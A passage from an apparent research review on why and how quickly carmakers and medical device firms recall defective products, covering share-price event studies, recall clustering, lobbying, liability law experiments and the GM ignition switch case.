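Suppose a failure costs $100,000 and happens to one car in 500, so the expected injury cost is $200 per car. If two-thirds of owners respond to a recall, a $150 repair costs the firm $100 per car sold, and a firm that is certain to avoid bankruptcy recalls the model. A $400 repair costs about $267 per car sold, so the same firm doesn't recall the model. A firm with a 60 percent chance of bankruptcy expects to pay only $80 per car for injuries, so it wouldn't recall the model even if the repair cost $150.

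Someone has to pay engineers to find out p and r before deciding whether to recall. A firm will pay only to study vehicle models that it would probably want to recall, which are those with many failures and cheap repairs. NHTSA can pay for only a limited number of studies. Manufacturers will study the models with the very worst safety records anyway, so NHTSA does better to study bad models that their makers have little reason to examine, such as those with costly repairs. As a result, the government's recalls in the theoretical model are the less hazardous ones.

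The finding on large recalls is weaker evidence that cost deters firms. A larger recall costs more, but it also prevents more injuries that the firm would have had to pay for. Both amounts rise in proportion to the number of cars sold, so that number cancels out of the inequality. Size matters in the model only because ten failures among a million cars are a weaker warning than ten among a thousand. Managers who simply dread a large bill would behave the same way, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

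The study also measures who started a recall, not how long the maker took to act. When the government starts a recall, the maker hasn't acted yet, but it might have known about the defect for three weeks or three years. Rupp and Taylor's model leaves out disclosure cost because it assumes victims receive full compensation whether or not there is a recall.

Publicity can also raise the maker's repair costs by bringing in more cars. Rupp and Taylor found that owners responded most to recalls for newsworthy, hazardous defects in domestic models in their first year.

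### Share prices and the cost of going first

Researchers usually measure disclosure cost with an event study. They use the rest of the market's movement to estimate how a firm's shares would have moved without the recall, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the announcement. *The effects of regulatory investigation, supplier defect, and product age* (Astvansh and Eshghi, 2023) applies this method to 612 recalls by 14 carmakers from 2009 to 2019. The average loss was 0.22 percent, or $81 million for the average carmaker in the sample.

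Investors reacted more harshly when a longer regulatory investigation had come before the recall, and more mildly when the product was older. Their reaction did not depend on whether the carmaker or a supplier had made the faulty part. Waiting therefore makes the fall in a firm's share price larger if NHTSA is already investigating, but smaller if it isn't, because the cars are older when the recall comes.

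Share prices also don't reflect part of the damage. Singh found that wholesale prices of recalled used vehicles fall by about 10 percent, and prices of the same maker's other vehicles in that segment fall by 5.54 percent. Whoever owns the cars at the time bears the loss first, and it affects the maker only indirectly.

#### Hiding in the herd

The stock market's reaction also depends on what other firms have just done. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Ujjal Mukherjee and four co-authors examined 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, to estimate how many recalls would have happened anyway, given each firm's models and the time of year, and how many followed another firm's recall.

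They found that 73 percent of recalls came in clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, gives an example from August 2017, after the years in the study. Ford recalled vehicles over leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall.

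When recalls cluster, the first firm to announce one suffers a share-price penalty up to 67 percent larger than a follower's, and the penalty grows with the time since the last cluster ended. Followers lose part of their advantage if they recall late in the cluster. The gap is wider before adjusting for differences between the firms. From five days before the announcement to five days after, the first firm's shares fell by 0.67 percent on average and the followers' by 0.16 percent. For a firm worth $30 billion, those are losses of $201 million and $48 million.

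These losses don't last. Over a window extended to 25 days after the announcement, the average falls were 0.07 and 0.04 percent, and neither was distinguishable from zero. A firm that hides its recall among others may be avoiding only a temporary fall in its share price, which matters more to a manager about to sell shares than to a long-term owner.

ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021) reports that 31 percent of Toyota's recalls started a cluster, compared with 5 to 9 percent for other firms. George Ball, a co-author of the study, thinks this suggests that firms like to announce recalls after a company with an excellent reputation for quality has done so.

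Firms could also recall at the same time because they share a faulty part. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since at least one follower recalled the same component as the first firm in only 81 of the 266 clusters. But a burst of press attention or a new official at NHTSA could also push several carmakers to clear their backlogs at once. The Hawkes model controls for the quarter, so it handles slow changes in these outside pressures better than sudden ones.

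Even if every cluster formed because firms were hiding their recalls among others, the wait would be short. There were 266 clusters in 48 years, so a new one began every 66 days on average. A firm ready to announce a recall could usually have joined others within a few weeks, at least in the busier later decades. That wait is only a small part of the average delay of 465 days. Clustering may even shorten some delays, because a firm that has kept a defect quiet for a year has a reason to announce it when a rival announces a recall first.

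Mukherjee and colleagues compared NHTSA with the FDA, using drug and device recalls from 2003 to 2012. The FDA requires a firm to give the dates on which it became aware of the defect and began the recall, so the agency can calculate each firm's delay. Kaitlin Wowak, a co-author, told Roddel that NHTSA has no such requirement. The chronology that carmakers send to NHTSA does contain dates, as the 2,120-recall data set shows, but someone has to read the text to find them. The researchers want NHTSA to add a searchable public field for the awareness date, at little cost.

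The averages of 136 days in health care and 465 days for vehicles are weak evidence that the FDA's rule works, because a contaminated batch of medicine is easier to identify than a weld that fails in some cars after six winters, and manufacturers choose the awareness date under either system. A public field for that date would make a long delay easier to see but would also give firms another reason to choose a late date.

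#### Going first, and fixing late

*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015 to study sales as well as share prices. It measured a firm's timing relative to recalls of competing products. Firms benefited from recalling after a competitor did, but the benefit shrank the longer they waited. Firms that recalled first in their sector did better on sales.

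The stock market and car buyers may therefore reward different things. Customers may credit the first firm to recall for its honesty, while its shareholders bear a drop in share price that later firms avoid. Buyers may also care less about a recall than investors do, or the firms that go first may have stronger brands. Toyota's prominence among cluster leaders makes this last explanation hard to dismiss.

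Kumar and colleagues also measured the time between a firm's notice to the government and the day owners hear that a remedy is available, and found that longer gaps hurt the firm. A carmaker that has no remedy ready must also write to owners twice, as NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) explains. A firm may therefore wait to disclose a defect until the parts are ready, while customers go on driving the cars. None of the models in the previous section includes this respectable reason for delay.

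### Severe defects take longer

In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Marketing*, Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and two co-authors found that carmakers took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe. They also found that more reputable brands recalled faster and that the stock market punished delay.

In Vath (2017), *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*, Jayachandran offered two explanations for the delay. The first is that nobody inside the firm wants to take responsibility for a serious problem, so information about it is not shared well. The second is that a serious problem needs more investigation, both to find the cause and to make sure that the remedy removes it. The first explanation is about incentives, while the second would apply even to a firm under no legal or shareholder pressure.

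Singh's summary of the study adds that severity slowed recalls less at brands with a reputation for reliability and at brands that had been through severe recalls before. Past recalls could make engineers better at tracing dangerous faults and managers less afraid that a big recall will end their careers.

Jia's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, gives the engineering explanation some support. It used text analysis on customer complaints linked to 991 US car recalls between 1993 and 2019. Recalls came sooner when complaints closely matched the defect behind the eventual recall, and later when they pointed to several possible faults. This delaying effect was stronger for severe defects and for complaints from many different sources.

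Both results could come from engineers trying to work out what is wrong. But a firm that would like to wait can also cite muddled complaints as a reason for more tests, and its motive to delay is strongest when the defect is severe. Jia's measure also relies on hindsight, because it scores complaints by how well they match the eventual recall, which nobody could have done at the time. Clear complaints may also describe simple defects, which would be quick to fix however customers described them.

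The studies finding that investors punish delay measure something different from those finding that firms gain by recalling after a rival, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A firm can announce a recall a week after its rival and still have known about the defect for two years. Investors might approve of its waiting for the rival but disapprove of the two-year delay. Slow recalls also tend to involve complicated, severe defects with more lawsuits to come, which alone could make the share price fall further.

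### Complaints or the regulator

A firm may issue a recall because complaints are accumulating or because it expects NHTSA to force one. These motives are hard to separate because the firm and NHTSA receive the same complaints. Two unpublished studies estimated game-theoretic models of the recall decision and reached opposite conclusions about which motive drives it.

Colak and Bray's working paper *Why do automakers initiate recalls?* (2019) found that carmakers' recalls are driven by complaints and not by the prospect of a government order, but Singh found that carmakers do act in anticipation of the regulator.

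In Singh's model, the carmaker and NHTSA each decide every quarter whether to start a recall. The carmaker recalls if

βX + γρ + ε ≥ 0.

X is what the researcher can observe, such as the number of complaints and crashes, and β is how much weight it carries. ρ is the carmaker's own estimate of the chance that NHTSA will start a recall, and ε is what only the carmaker knows. The dispute is about γ, which is zero if the carmaker ignores the regulator and positive if it recalls more readily when it thinks an order is coming.

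Because nobody records ρ, Singh first estimates it from observable data on how often NHTSA starts recalls under similar conditions, then puts the estimate into the carmaker's equation. A matching equation describes NHTSA, which may hold back if it expects the carmaker to act. NHTSA had good reason to rely on carmakers in those years. Singh quotes a 2015 interview in which the agency's head said that seven to nine people had to look through 77,000 complaints.

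If complaints alone determined ρ, it would be hard to separate the carmaker's reaction to the complaints from its reaction to NHTSA's likely response to them. Separating the two requires a factor that changes only one side's costs. For instance, a large dealer network makes repairs easier for the carmaker but gives NHTSA no obvious reason to act. The results depend heavily on which factors a study uses, so studies that use different ones can get different values of γ from similar recalls.

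Singh points to two further differences from Colak and Bray. The first is that Singh leaves out recalls of parts from outside suppliers, which accounted for 66 percent of recalls between 2003 and 2016, and studies 891 recall decisions by 23 makes, such as Honda or Chevrolet, on parts that the carmakers are responsible for. When Takata's airbags turned out to be defective, for example, 19 carmakers had to recall vehicles, and each had little control over the decision. A carmaker that recalls because its supplier has found a fault isn't trying to beat the regulator. If two-thirds of the recalls in a sample were of that kind, the average response to the regulator could look close to zero even if carmakers responded strongly over their own parts.

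The second difference is that Singh allows for information that the carmaker and NHTSA share but the researcher can't see, such as the results of a vehicle test. Without this, if a bad test result led both towards a recall, one could appear to be reacting to the other. Allowing for shared information should usually make the estimated reaction smaller, so it probably doesn't explain why Singh found a reaction. The supplier parts are the more likely reason.

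On that reading, both results could be right about different recalls. Singh's applies to about a third of them, and Colak and Bray's describes the average over a wider set. Neither measures how many days a firm waited. A firm that recalls to forestall NHTSA may have known about the defect for a year and acted only when the agency began paying attention to the firm.

### News, lobbying and powerful executives

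In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi tested whether press coverage makes firms more willing to recall. They followed 22 carmakers monthly from June 2009 to December 2020, for a total of 2,921 observations. They counted a recall as voluntary if NHTSA hadn't already opened an investigation into the vehicles. Under this definition, even Honda's airbag recalls were voluntary, although the harm was severe.

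More news about the safety of a firm's products led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the news was negative. Positive news did not change this effect. High media ratings weakened it, perhaps because managers with well-rated cars felt less need to respond. The effect appeared only for severe defects and not for recalls that followed an investigation.

A firm with more defects could attract more news coverage and also issue more recalls. Astvansh, Wang and Shi try to remove this problem with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the changes in news coverage that some outside factor predicts. They also find no effect on involuntary recalls, which is evidence against this explanation because a wave of bad cars should increase both voluntary and involuntary recalls. But they measure the amount recalled, so they can't tell whether more news in a month brings forward recalls of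 old defects or uncovers new ones.

In the 2024 article, Astvansh reports that firms recall fewer units when news coverage is critical and more when it is positive. On the social network X, by contrast, criticism is associated with more recalls and praise has little effect. When both kinds of media are critical, the second adds little to the pressure from the first.

The earlier study found that negative news strengthens the push towards recalls, while the later one found that criticism discourages them. They may conflict partly because the earlier study measures the amount of coverage and then tests whether its tone changes the effect, whereas the later one examines tone itself. Until somebody reconciles the two on the same data, it would be unwise to say that a hostile press makes firms more open.

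Political influence may instead reduce recalls. In 504 quarterly observations, Singh found that each additional $417,014 a carmaker spent on lobbying in a quarter was associated with one fewer voluntary recall. The regulator also started fewer recalls of firms that lobbied more. In the raw data, firms that lobby more have more recalls because they are bigger, so Singh used only the variation in lobbying predicted by individual campaign contributions near the firms' headquarters and plants.

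The estimated effect is large enough to warrant caution. The average firm spent $670,000 on lobbying and made 1.1 voluntary recalls a quarter. Taken literally, the estimate means that such a firm would make about 2.7 if it stopped lobbying. Lobbying would then be suppressing more than half of all voluntary recalls, and an effect that large would be hard to miss.

Jia also studied firms whose chief executive chairs the board, using data on 19 carmakers from 1994 to 2019. These firms had fewer recalls, particularly if they had plenty of cash or if the chief executive had held such a job before. An executive with that much power might build better cars, or might find it easier to overrule engineers who want a recall. The lobbying results are ambiguous in the same way, because recall counts fall both when there are fewer defects and when firms hide more of them.

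### Defects that never reach the data

Undisclosed defects reduce the number of cases in a study and can also distort, or even reverse, its comparisons. Suppose carmakers learn of 100 severe defects and 100 mild ones and treat both kinds the same way, recalling 70 of each after 100 days and hiding the other 30. The hidden severe defects are all discovered after 1,000 days, because people have died and lawyers have found the cause. The hidden mild ones are never discovered. A researcher would calculate an average of 370 days for severe defects and 100 days for mild ones, and would wrongly conclude that firms take longer to act on severe defects.

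This could produce Eilert and colleagues' result even if manufacturers were no more reluctant to admit severe defects than less severe ones. Data on completed recalls do not show how much of the result it explains.

The problem would be worse if firms hide mainly the moderately harmful defects, as in the model by Cho and colleagues. Recall data would then lack the cases in which a firm's decision was closest, the ones that a change in fines or damages would affect most. Because those cases are missing, a study of the remaining defects could find that incentives hardly matter.

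Event studies also measure the fall in share price only for recalls that firms made, at times the firms largely chose. A defect is more likely to go undisclosed if disclosure would cost the firm 10 percent of its value than if it would cost 0.22 percent. The average fall therefore understates the cost of disclosure for a firm deciding whether to stay silent.

Instead of starting from recalls, studies can recover some of the missing cases by starting from complaints or, as Damavandi and Astvansh did, from investigations. But NHTSA can investigate only the problems it notices, and it notices severe and common ones first. Government-started recalls, such as those Rupp and Taylor counted, also help because they include some defects that the makers would have left alone.

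Firms with high disclosure costs also differ in size, brand and the cars they make, so better statistics on the same records won't remove the remaining doubt about whether those costs affect disclosure. Researchers can learn more when a court ruling or new law changes the costs for some firms but not for similar ones. Even then, a rise in recalls may mean that firms are disclosing more defects or that their products have become worse.

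## Natural experiments: what happened when legal exposure changed

A natural experiment is a change in law or circumstance that affects some firms but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups before and after it. Suppose firms in states with a new law go from ten recalls a year to eight, while firms in other states go from ten to eleven. The law's estimated effect is three fewer recalls a year, because without it the first group would presumably have gained one too. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

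The estimate is wrong if the two groups were already diverging before the law changed. If the new law didn't change the risk of lawsuits, the comparison can't show how that risk affects firms. Both problems matter for the main natural experiment on recalls.

### Protecting managers from their shareholders

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue a company's directors and managers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, shareholders brought such a suit over the board's oversight of safety, and current and former directors agreed to a $225 million settlement. Investors who bought shares while a firm concealed a defect can sue separately over their own losses.

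Between 1989 and 2015, about half the US states adopted universal demand laws, which make derivative suits harder to bring. Under these laws, a shareholder must first ask the board to take legal action against the people responsible. Board members are often among those people, so they typically refuse, and judges tend to respect the refusal and dismiss the case. A firm is subject to the law of the state where it is incorporated, regardless of where it sells its products, so two competing toy makers can face different rules.

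Firms in states with these laws were almost 30 percent less likely to announce a recall, according to *The Boeing Lesson* by Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues, which uses more than 30 years of data on thousands of firms. When these firms did recall a product, they waited about 50 percent longer, the researchers write in an article for The Conversation.

Their explanation is that managers want to avoid the immediate costs of a recall, such as lost sales and a damaged reputation. Hiding a defect may cost the company more later, but managers have less to fear from those later costs when shareholders can't easily sue them. On this account, the laws reduce only the part of the penalty for concealment that falls on managers personally, and don't change the costs of repair or disclosure. Theoretical models of recalls mostly treat the firm as a single decision-maker, so they leave out this effect.

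The longer wait can't account for most of the missing recalls. If every firm began to take 600 days instead of 400 after the law took effect, recalls would stop for 200 days and then resume at the old rate, which would remove about 5 percent of them over ten years. The rest of the drop has to come from firms that had fewer defects or never recalled the defective products. The effect remained after Hoffmann and colleagues controlled for improvements in product quality. If their measure of quality relied on known problems, it would also have improved when firms hid problems, so controlling for it could understate the effect.

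The wait figure is harder to interpret, because Hoffmann and colleagues do not say in the article when the wait begins. If it begins at the first sale, it includes time when nobody knew about the defect, as it does in the toy study.

The effect on recalls was 10 percent smaller in firms where institutional investors, such as pension funds, held many of the shares, and 11 percent smaller in firms whose financial filings showed a strong focus on customers. If those percentages are proportions of the original effect, a 30 percent drop would become a drop of about 27 percent, so neither factor offered much protection.

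Managers also delay recalls without the protection of a universal demand law. Hoffmann and colleagues mention the exercise company Peloton, which recalled its treadmills in 2021 after insisting for weeks that customers had no reason to stop using them. Dozens of people had been injured, and one child had reportedly died. Peloton, like Boeing, is a Delaware company, and Delaware has no such law.

### Did the laws reduce lawsuits at all?

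In *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (2022), Donelson, Kettell and colleagues collected the derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and tested whether such suits became less common after a state adopted a universal demand law. They found that the laws had "no meaningful impact".

Toynbee, one of the study's four researchers, gives several reasons in a summary also called *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*. Derivative suits in the adopting states were rare both before and after the laws. A shareholder whose demand the board refuses can still argue in court that the refusal was improper, and not every state enforces the demand requirement. Legislators generally passed it as part of a wider revision of company law, and there is little evidence that they or practising lawyers considered it important. The number of suits did change in some states, but the differences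 between states appear to come from trends that were already diverging.

Managers could have felt safer even if the number of suits stayed the same. Donelson and colleagues tested this by examining aggressive accounting, voluntary disclosure, executive pay and corporate governance. Some of these changed, but the results appeared or disappeared with small adjustments to the statistical model, and many of the changes had begun before the laws.

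Ahn, Patatoukas and Solomon, in *Identifying Corporate Governance Shocks*, found the same timing problem when they checked individual firms by hand. Earlier research had concluded that managers protected by these laws adopted more takeover defences, but firms had announced the vast majority of those changes before the laws passed.

Some of the large literature on the laws fits badly with the idea that protected managers conceal more. Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that the laws made sudden collapses in a firm's share price less likely. Researchers often attribute such collapses to managers who hide bad news until it all comes out at once, so fewer collapses would suggest less hiding. Managers might become franker about earnings and more secretive about defects, but then protection from shareholders doesn't simply encourage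 hiding. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* found that firms spent more on research and produced more valuable patents after 23 states passed the laws. If the laws barely affected lawsuits, all of these effects must have another cause.

Donelson and colleagues' findings don't fully refute the recall result. Their data begin in 1996, seven years after Georgia became the first state to adopt such a law, so they can't show what happened to suits in the earliest adopting states. They also didn't examine recalls. Perhaps managers felt freer about product safety but not about accounting or pay. That is less likely because, as Toynbee notes, standalone derivative suits most often concern pay, mergers and deals with insiders.

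Firms in the adopting states seem to have recalled less, but other changes in company law that came in the same package may be part of the reason. These laws provide little evidence that fear of being sued personally makes managers recall sooner. Hoffmann and colleagues propose letting shareholders skip the demand in cases about consumer safety, but if Donelson and colleagues are right, that would change little. The data are also weak evidence for Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusion that Australia and the United Kingdom, where such suits are also difficult, have fewer recalls than they could.

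### Injury reports that lawyers couldn't see

Research on medical devices comes closer to product liability because it tracks lawsuits by injured patients. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and makers of most Class I devices, the least risky, only have to register with the agency. Class II devices usually go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, the strictest review, which requires clinical evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of mostly young device firms in which the average cost was $24 million for 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval.

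Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. They focused on mass litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar suits together. Sixteen of the firms faced mass litigation, which affected only 28 of 2,089 product categories but involved more than 215,000 cases.

A forgotten FDA program let researchers test whether public information leads to lawsuits. In the 1990s, about 15 staff members had to review thousands of injury and malfunction reports a month, according to a former official. So from 1999, the agency let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead of separate reports. It left these out of its public database, mainly, it said, because the format didn't fit. Kaiser Health News revealed the program in March 2019, and the FDA ended it that June. By then the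 agency had received 5.8 million hidden reports, compared with 8.2 million public ones over the same years.

Only the public reports led to lawsuits. For every 1,000 additional public reports about a firm's devices in a category, the chance that the firm was in mass litigation in that category that year rose by 0.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the sample average of 0.4 percent. An additional 1,000 hidden reports made no difference.

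Overall, 39 percent of the hidden reports involved injury or death, compared with roughly 36 percent of public ones, so milder harm does not seem to explain why the hidden reports failed to attract lawyers. The FDA's guidelines did keep deaths and some serious injuries out of the program, and a firm with more serious events in a category sent fewer reports to it. The result also held without the 12 categories the FDA began with, whose hazards were familiar enough that lawyers might already have known about some of the hidden problems.

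This is some of the best evidence for the premise behind Ben-Shahar's argument that a recall invites lawsuits, because similar injuries led to claims only where people could look them up. It also suggests that publishing injury reports gives manufacturers a reason to report less if they expect lawyers to search the database. American law generally keeps these mandatory reports out of civil trials partly for that reason, and European regulators have refused to publish theirs.

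Galasso and Luo leave open whether publicity makes firms report less. People in the industry told them that firms didn't commonly use the hidden program to conceal serious incidents, and the pattern of reports is consistent with that. But they did not test whether firms reported injuries sooner or more fully when only the agency could read the reports.

### The Riegel ruling

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients can't bring state-law claims over the aspects of a device that the FDA has examined in premarket approval, usually its design. Defenders of this immunity usually argue that the FDA has weighed a device's benefits to all patients against its risks, while a jury sees one person the device harmed. Devices that went through 510(k) did not get this immunity.

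Galasso and Luo compared devices with premarket approval to the 510(k) devices with the most injury reports. After the Riegel ruling, the yearly chance of mass litigation over the premarket-approved devices fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to the 510(k) devices. Lawyers looked for ways around the ruling, for example by suing over manufacturing faults instead of designs, but the number of cases still fell. Riegel is therefore a much better experiment than universal demand laws, for which Donelson and colleagues could not detect a change in legal exposure.

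*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that after the ruling, approvals rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with the ruling having moved some of the liability from manufacturers to doctors. Manufacturers evidently consider expected lawsuits when they decide what to sell. We can't infer from this whether they also do so when deciding whether to reveal a defect.

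### Lawsuits slow down new products, including safer ones

In the product categories that eventually faced mass litigation, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA with at least one new device in a year without litigation. During litigation, a defendant's chance dropped by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. Other firms selling the same kind of device also applied less often, but the decline was half as large. Galasso and Luo found no decline in neighbouring categories, and defendants' patenting, if anything, increased.

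They also used the hidden reports and the Riegel ruling to isolate changes in litigation unrelated to a firm's plans for new products. These estimates point in the same direction as the simple comparison but are far larger. Taken literally, they mean that litigation lowers the chance of a new application by 109 to 353 percentage points, which is impossible because the chance starts at 37 percent.

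The Riegel estimate, for example, divides the change in new applications by the change in litigation. Litigation fell by about 3 percentage points in the protected categories, and the estimate implies that applications there rose by a little over 4 points, so each point of litigation appears to reduce applications by 1.4 points. But firms, including those nobody was suing, may have developed more of these devices because they expected fewer suits, as Gentry and McMichael's finding suggests. If so, the method attributes the whole rise to the few lawsuits that disappeared. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, and 40 percent is the more believable size.

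The timing of the drop matters more for defects. A typical mass litigation lasts about seven years. Applications fell soon after litigation began, stayed low throughout, and returned to normal from around the second year after it ended, however long the case had lasted. If firms had only needed time to design something safer, applications should have recovered after a certain number of years, even with the case still running.

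Galasso and Luo think that firms are partly waiting for the case to end, because a redesign could help the plaintiffs show that the old design was defective. Rule 407 limits that use in federal courts, but state rules vary, and plaintiffs' lawyers can find other uses for a redesign. Defence lawyers therefore advise caution about changing a product during litigation. The same firms filed more patents related to safety. Some of them may have designed a better device while doctors went on implanting the old one, in which case the lawsuits would have delayed the fixing of a defect.

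Galasso and Luo still conclude that American product liability does not substantially discourage innovation overall. Most of the losses are confined to the devices in dispute, and two earlier studies linked a higher risk of liability to more research before anyone had sued. One of these, their own 2017 study, found that after some states reduced doctors' liability, inventors there filed fewer device patents than inventors elsewhere.

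Liability has done more damage where it fell on a firm with little to gain from the product. Galasso and Luo studied a surge in lawsuits against suppliers of the polymers in medical implants (*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, 2022). The main target was DuPont, which faced mass litigation after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt. Large suppliers withdrew from the market, and innovation in implants fell sharply, but there was no such fall in the suppliers' own polymer patenting.

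### Safer devices or fewer reports

Lawsuits also seem to make later devices safer. Devices that firms introduced during litigation had fewer reports of injury and death than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. The share of reports that involved serious harm fell too. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients received each device, though, so reports could have fallen partly because fewer patients used the devices. Doctors may also have avoided using types of device with a bad reputation in their sickest patients.

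Rogers studied what happens when the FDA moves a type of device to a lower class. A move from Class III to Class II replaces premarket approval with the easier 510(k) procedure. These moves caused a large increase in patents and new devices, with no consistent change in safety, though hospitalizations may have risen. Rogers argues that they left firms' liability largely unchanged, because in the 1990s manufacturers of many Class II devices also had substantial protection in court.

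A move from Class II to Class I was different because it exposed firms to more liability. They no longer faced the review but lost the defence that they had complied with it. The reclassified devices had 61 to 71 percent fewer reported hospitalizations a year than similar devices that were not reclassified. Deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70 percent, but this estimate is only suggestive because deaths were already rare, at about one every five years per device type. Patents in the reclassified categories became roughly twice as likely to emphasize safety.

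Rogers attributes the improvement to liability because of two further results. The gains were larger at big firms, which can't escape a judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones, and this fits the role of bankruptcy in Rupp and Taylor's model. Safety also did not improve when the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after firms had already lost the compliance defence. For small firms, Rogers suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers could insist on maintenance, incident reporting and participation in recalls.

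It is less certain how much liability rose. Rogers' main sample is 56 device types that the FDA moved to a different class after 1996. Galasso and Luo trace the Supreme Court's view that 510(k) devices deserve no immunity to *Medtronic v. Lohr*, decided in 1996. If lower courts quickly followed that decision, the devices lost much of their protection before they changed class. But Rogers describes the protection as substantial in the 1990s and still available to some Class II devices today, so the size of the increase may depend on how individual courts ruled.

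A bigger problem is that the safety data depend on disclosure, because the FDA learns of most device injuries from manufacturers. Reported injuries would fall if greater liability made firms more careful, but also if it made them report less. Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces the duty to report serious events, and that reports didn't fall after the 2015 change. The 2015 evidence rules out firms reporting less simply because their device has moved to a lower class, but not an effect of liability on reporting, because liability did not change that year.

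The gains at large firms don't settle the question either, since the firms with the most to lose in court have the strongest reason both to take care and to leave injuries unreported. The patents are better evidence, because writing about safety in a patent application wouldn't obviously help a firm conceal injuries. For 15 of the device types, Rogers could divide injuries by the number of medical procedures that used the device. The decline became slightly stronger, which is evidence against the objection that injuries fell only because the devices were used less. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the data can't show how much of it comes from unreported injuries.

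### Recalls are the missing outcome

Liability could lead firms to design safer products, sell fewer new ones, or reveal defects sooner, and we can learn little about one of these effects from evidence of another. In a 2012 model by Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua, which Galasso and Luo describe, a firm can invest in safety before the sale or fix problems afterwards, and higher liability forces a trade-off between the two. Over some range, a firm facing more liability would spend less on the original design. Evidence that new devices became safer therefore can't replace evidence about recalls.

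| Change | New products | Reported injuries | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal demand laws | more patents | no estimate | almost 30% fewer, and later |
| Mass litigation over devices | about 40% fewer applications | fewer from later devices | only a control variable |
| Riegel ruling | more high-risk approvals | no estimate | no estimate |
| Device moved from Class II to Class I | more patents, but not in every comparison | fewer | no estimate |

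The only figures in the last column come from shareholder laws, and it is disputed whether those laws affected lawsuits. Studies linking product liability itself to the time to recall either don't exist or are very hard to find. Galasso and Luo had recall data, in which firms carried out at least one of the two more serious kinds of recall in 4 percent of the yearly observations for 2003–2020. They used the data to check whether recalls explained the drop in new products, and accounting for recalls made almost no difference to their result. They did not examine whether firms facing lawsuits recalled their devices sooner or later.

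Riegel would suit such a study because systematic FDA recall data begin in 2003, five years before the ruling. Firms tell the agency when they learned of a problem and when they began the recall, so researchers could compare that interval for devices that gained immunity and for high-risk 510(k) devices that didn't.

If fear of damages makes firms act, immunity should have slowed recalls of the protected devices. But if firms delay recalls because they attract claims, immunity should have sped recalls up, most of all for implants that many patients already have, since those patients are the ones who would sue. An average over all devices could hide both effects, so it would be important to separate devices by how many were already in use.

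Even this study could mislead, because immunity might change which awareness date manufacturers report. A firm that patients can't sue has less reason to report a late date, so the time to recall could appear to lengthen even if firms acted no more slowly. The total number of recalls would help to check for this, as would injury reports from hospitals, whose dates the manufacturer doesn't control.

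## Case files: how long firms stayed silent, and what it cost them

Criminal investigations and lawsuits have made public some of the emails, test results and meeting notes that firms produced before a recall. The two fullest files concern General Motors (GM) and Toyota, which each admitted misleading American consumers about a dangerous defect.

### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's defect was a weak ignition switch in small cars such as the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM admitted the facts below in its settlement with prosecutors, and the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, includes them.

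An engineer approved the switch for production in 2002, although tests had shown that it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Complaints began almost immediately. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into improving new cars. Engineers considered a stronger switch and a different key, then closed the inquiry in March 2005 because neither was "an acceptable business case". A better key would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that a sudden loss of steering and brake power was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but the other engineers disagreed.

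In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could switch it off. GM publicly acknowledged this but told a newspaper that it wasn't a safety issue. It also sent dealers a bulletin offering an insert for the key. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Customers would naturally use that word, so a dealer who searched for it wouldn't find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers had received the insert by 2014. NHTSA had agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect, but the manager evidently wasn't confident that the agency would agree in this case.

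In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one for new cars and, against GM's normal practice, kept the old part number. This silent fix did nothing for cars already on the road. It also misled GM's own investigators, who later saw airbags failing in older Cobalts but not in newer ones and couldn't explain it, because both appeared to have the same switch. In 2012 one of them asked the engineer about changes, and the engineer denied making any that mattered.

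By then outsiders had worked out the link. A police officer and a team at Indiana University each wrote in 2007 that the airbags in a fatal Wisconsin crash had probably failed because the key was in the "accessory" position, and the university team cited GM's bulletin. NHTSA asked GM about Cobalt airbags that spring. GM put the subject on the agenda of its recall process, but its investigators did nothing further at the time.

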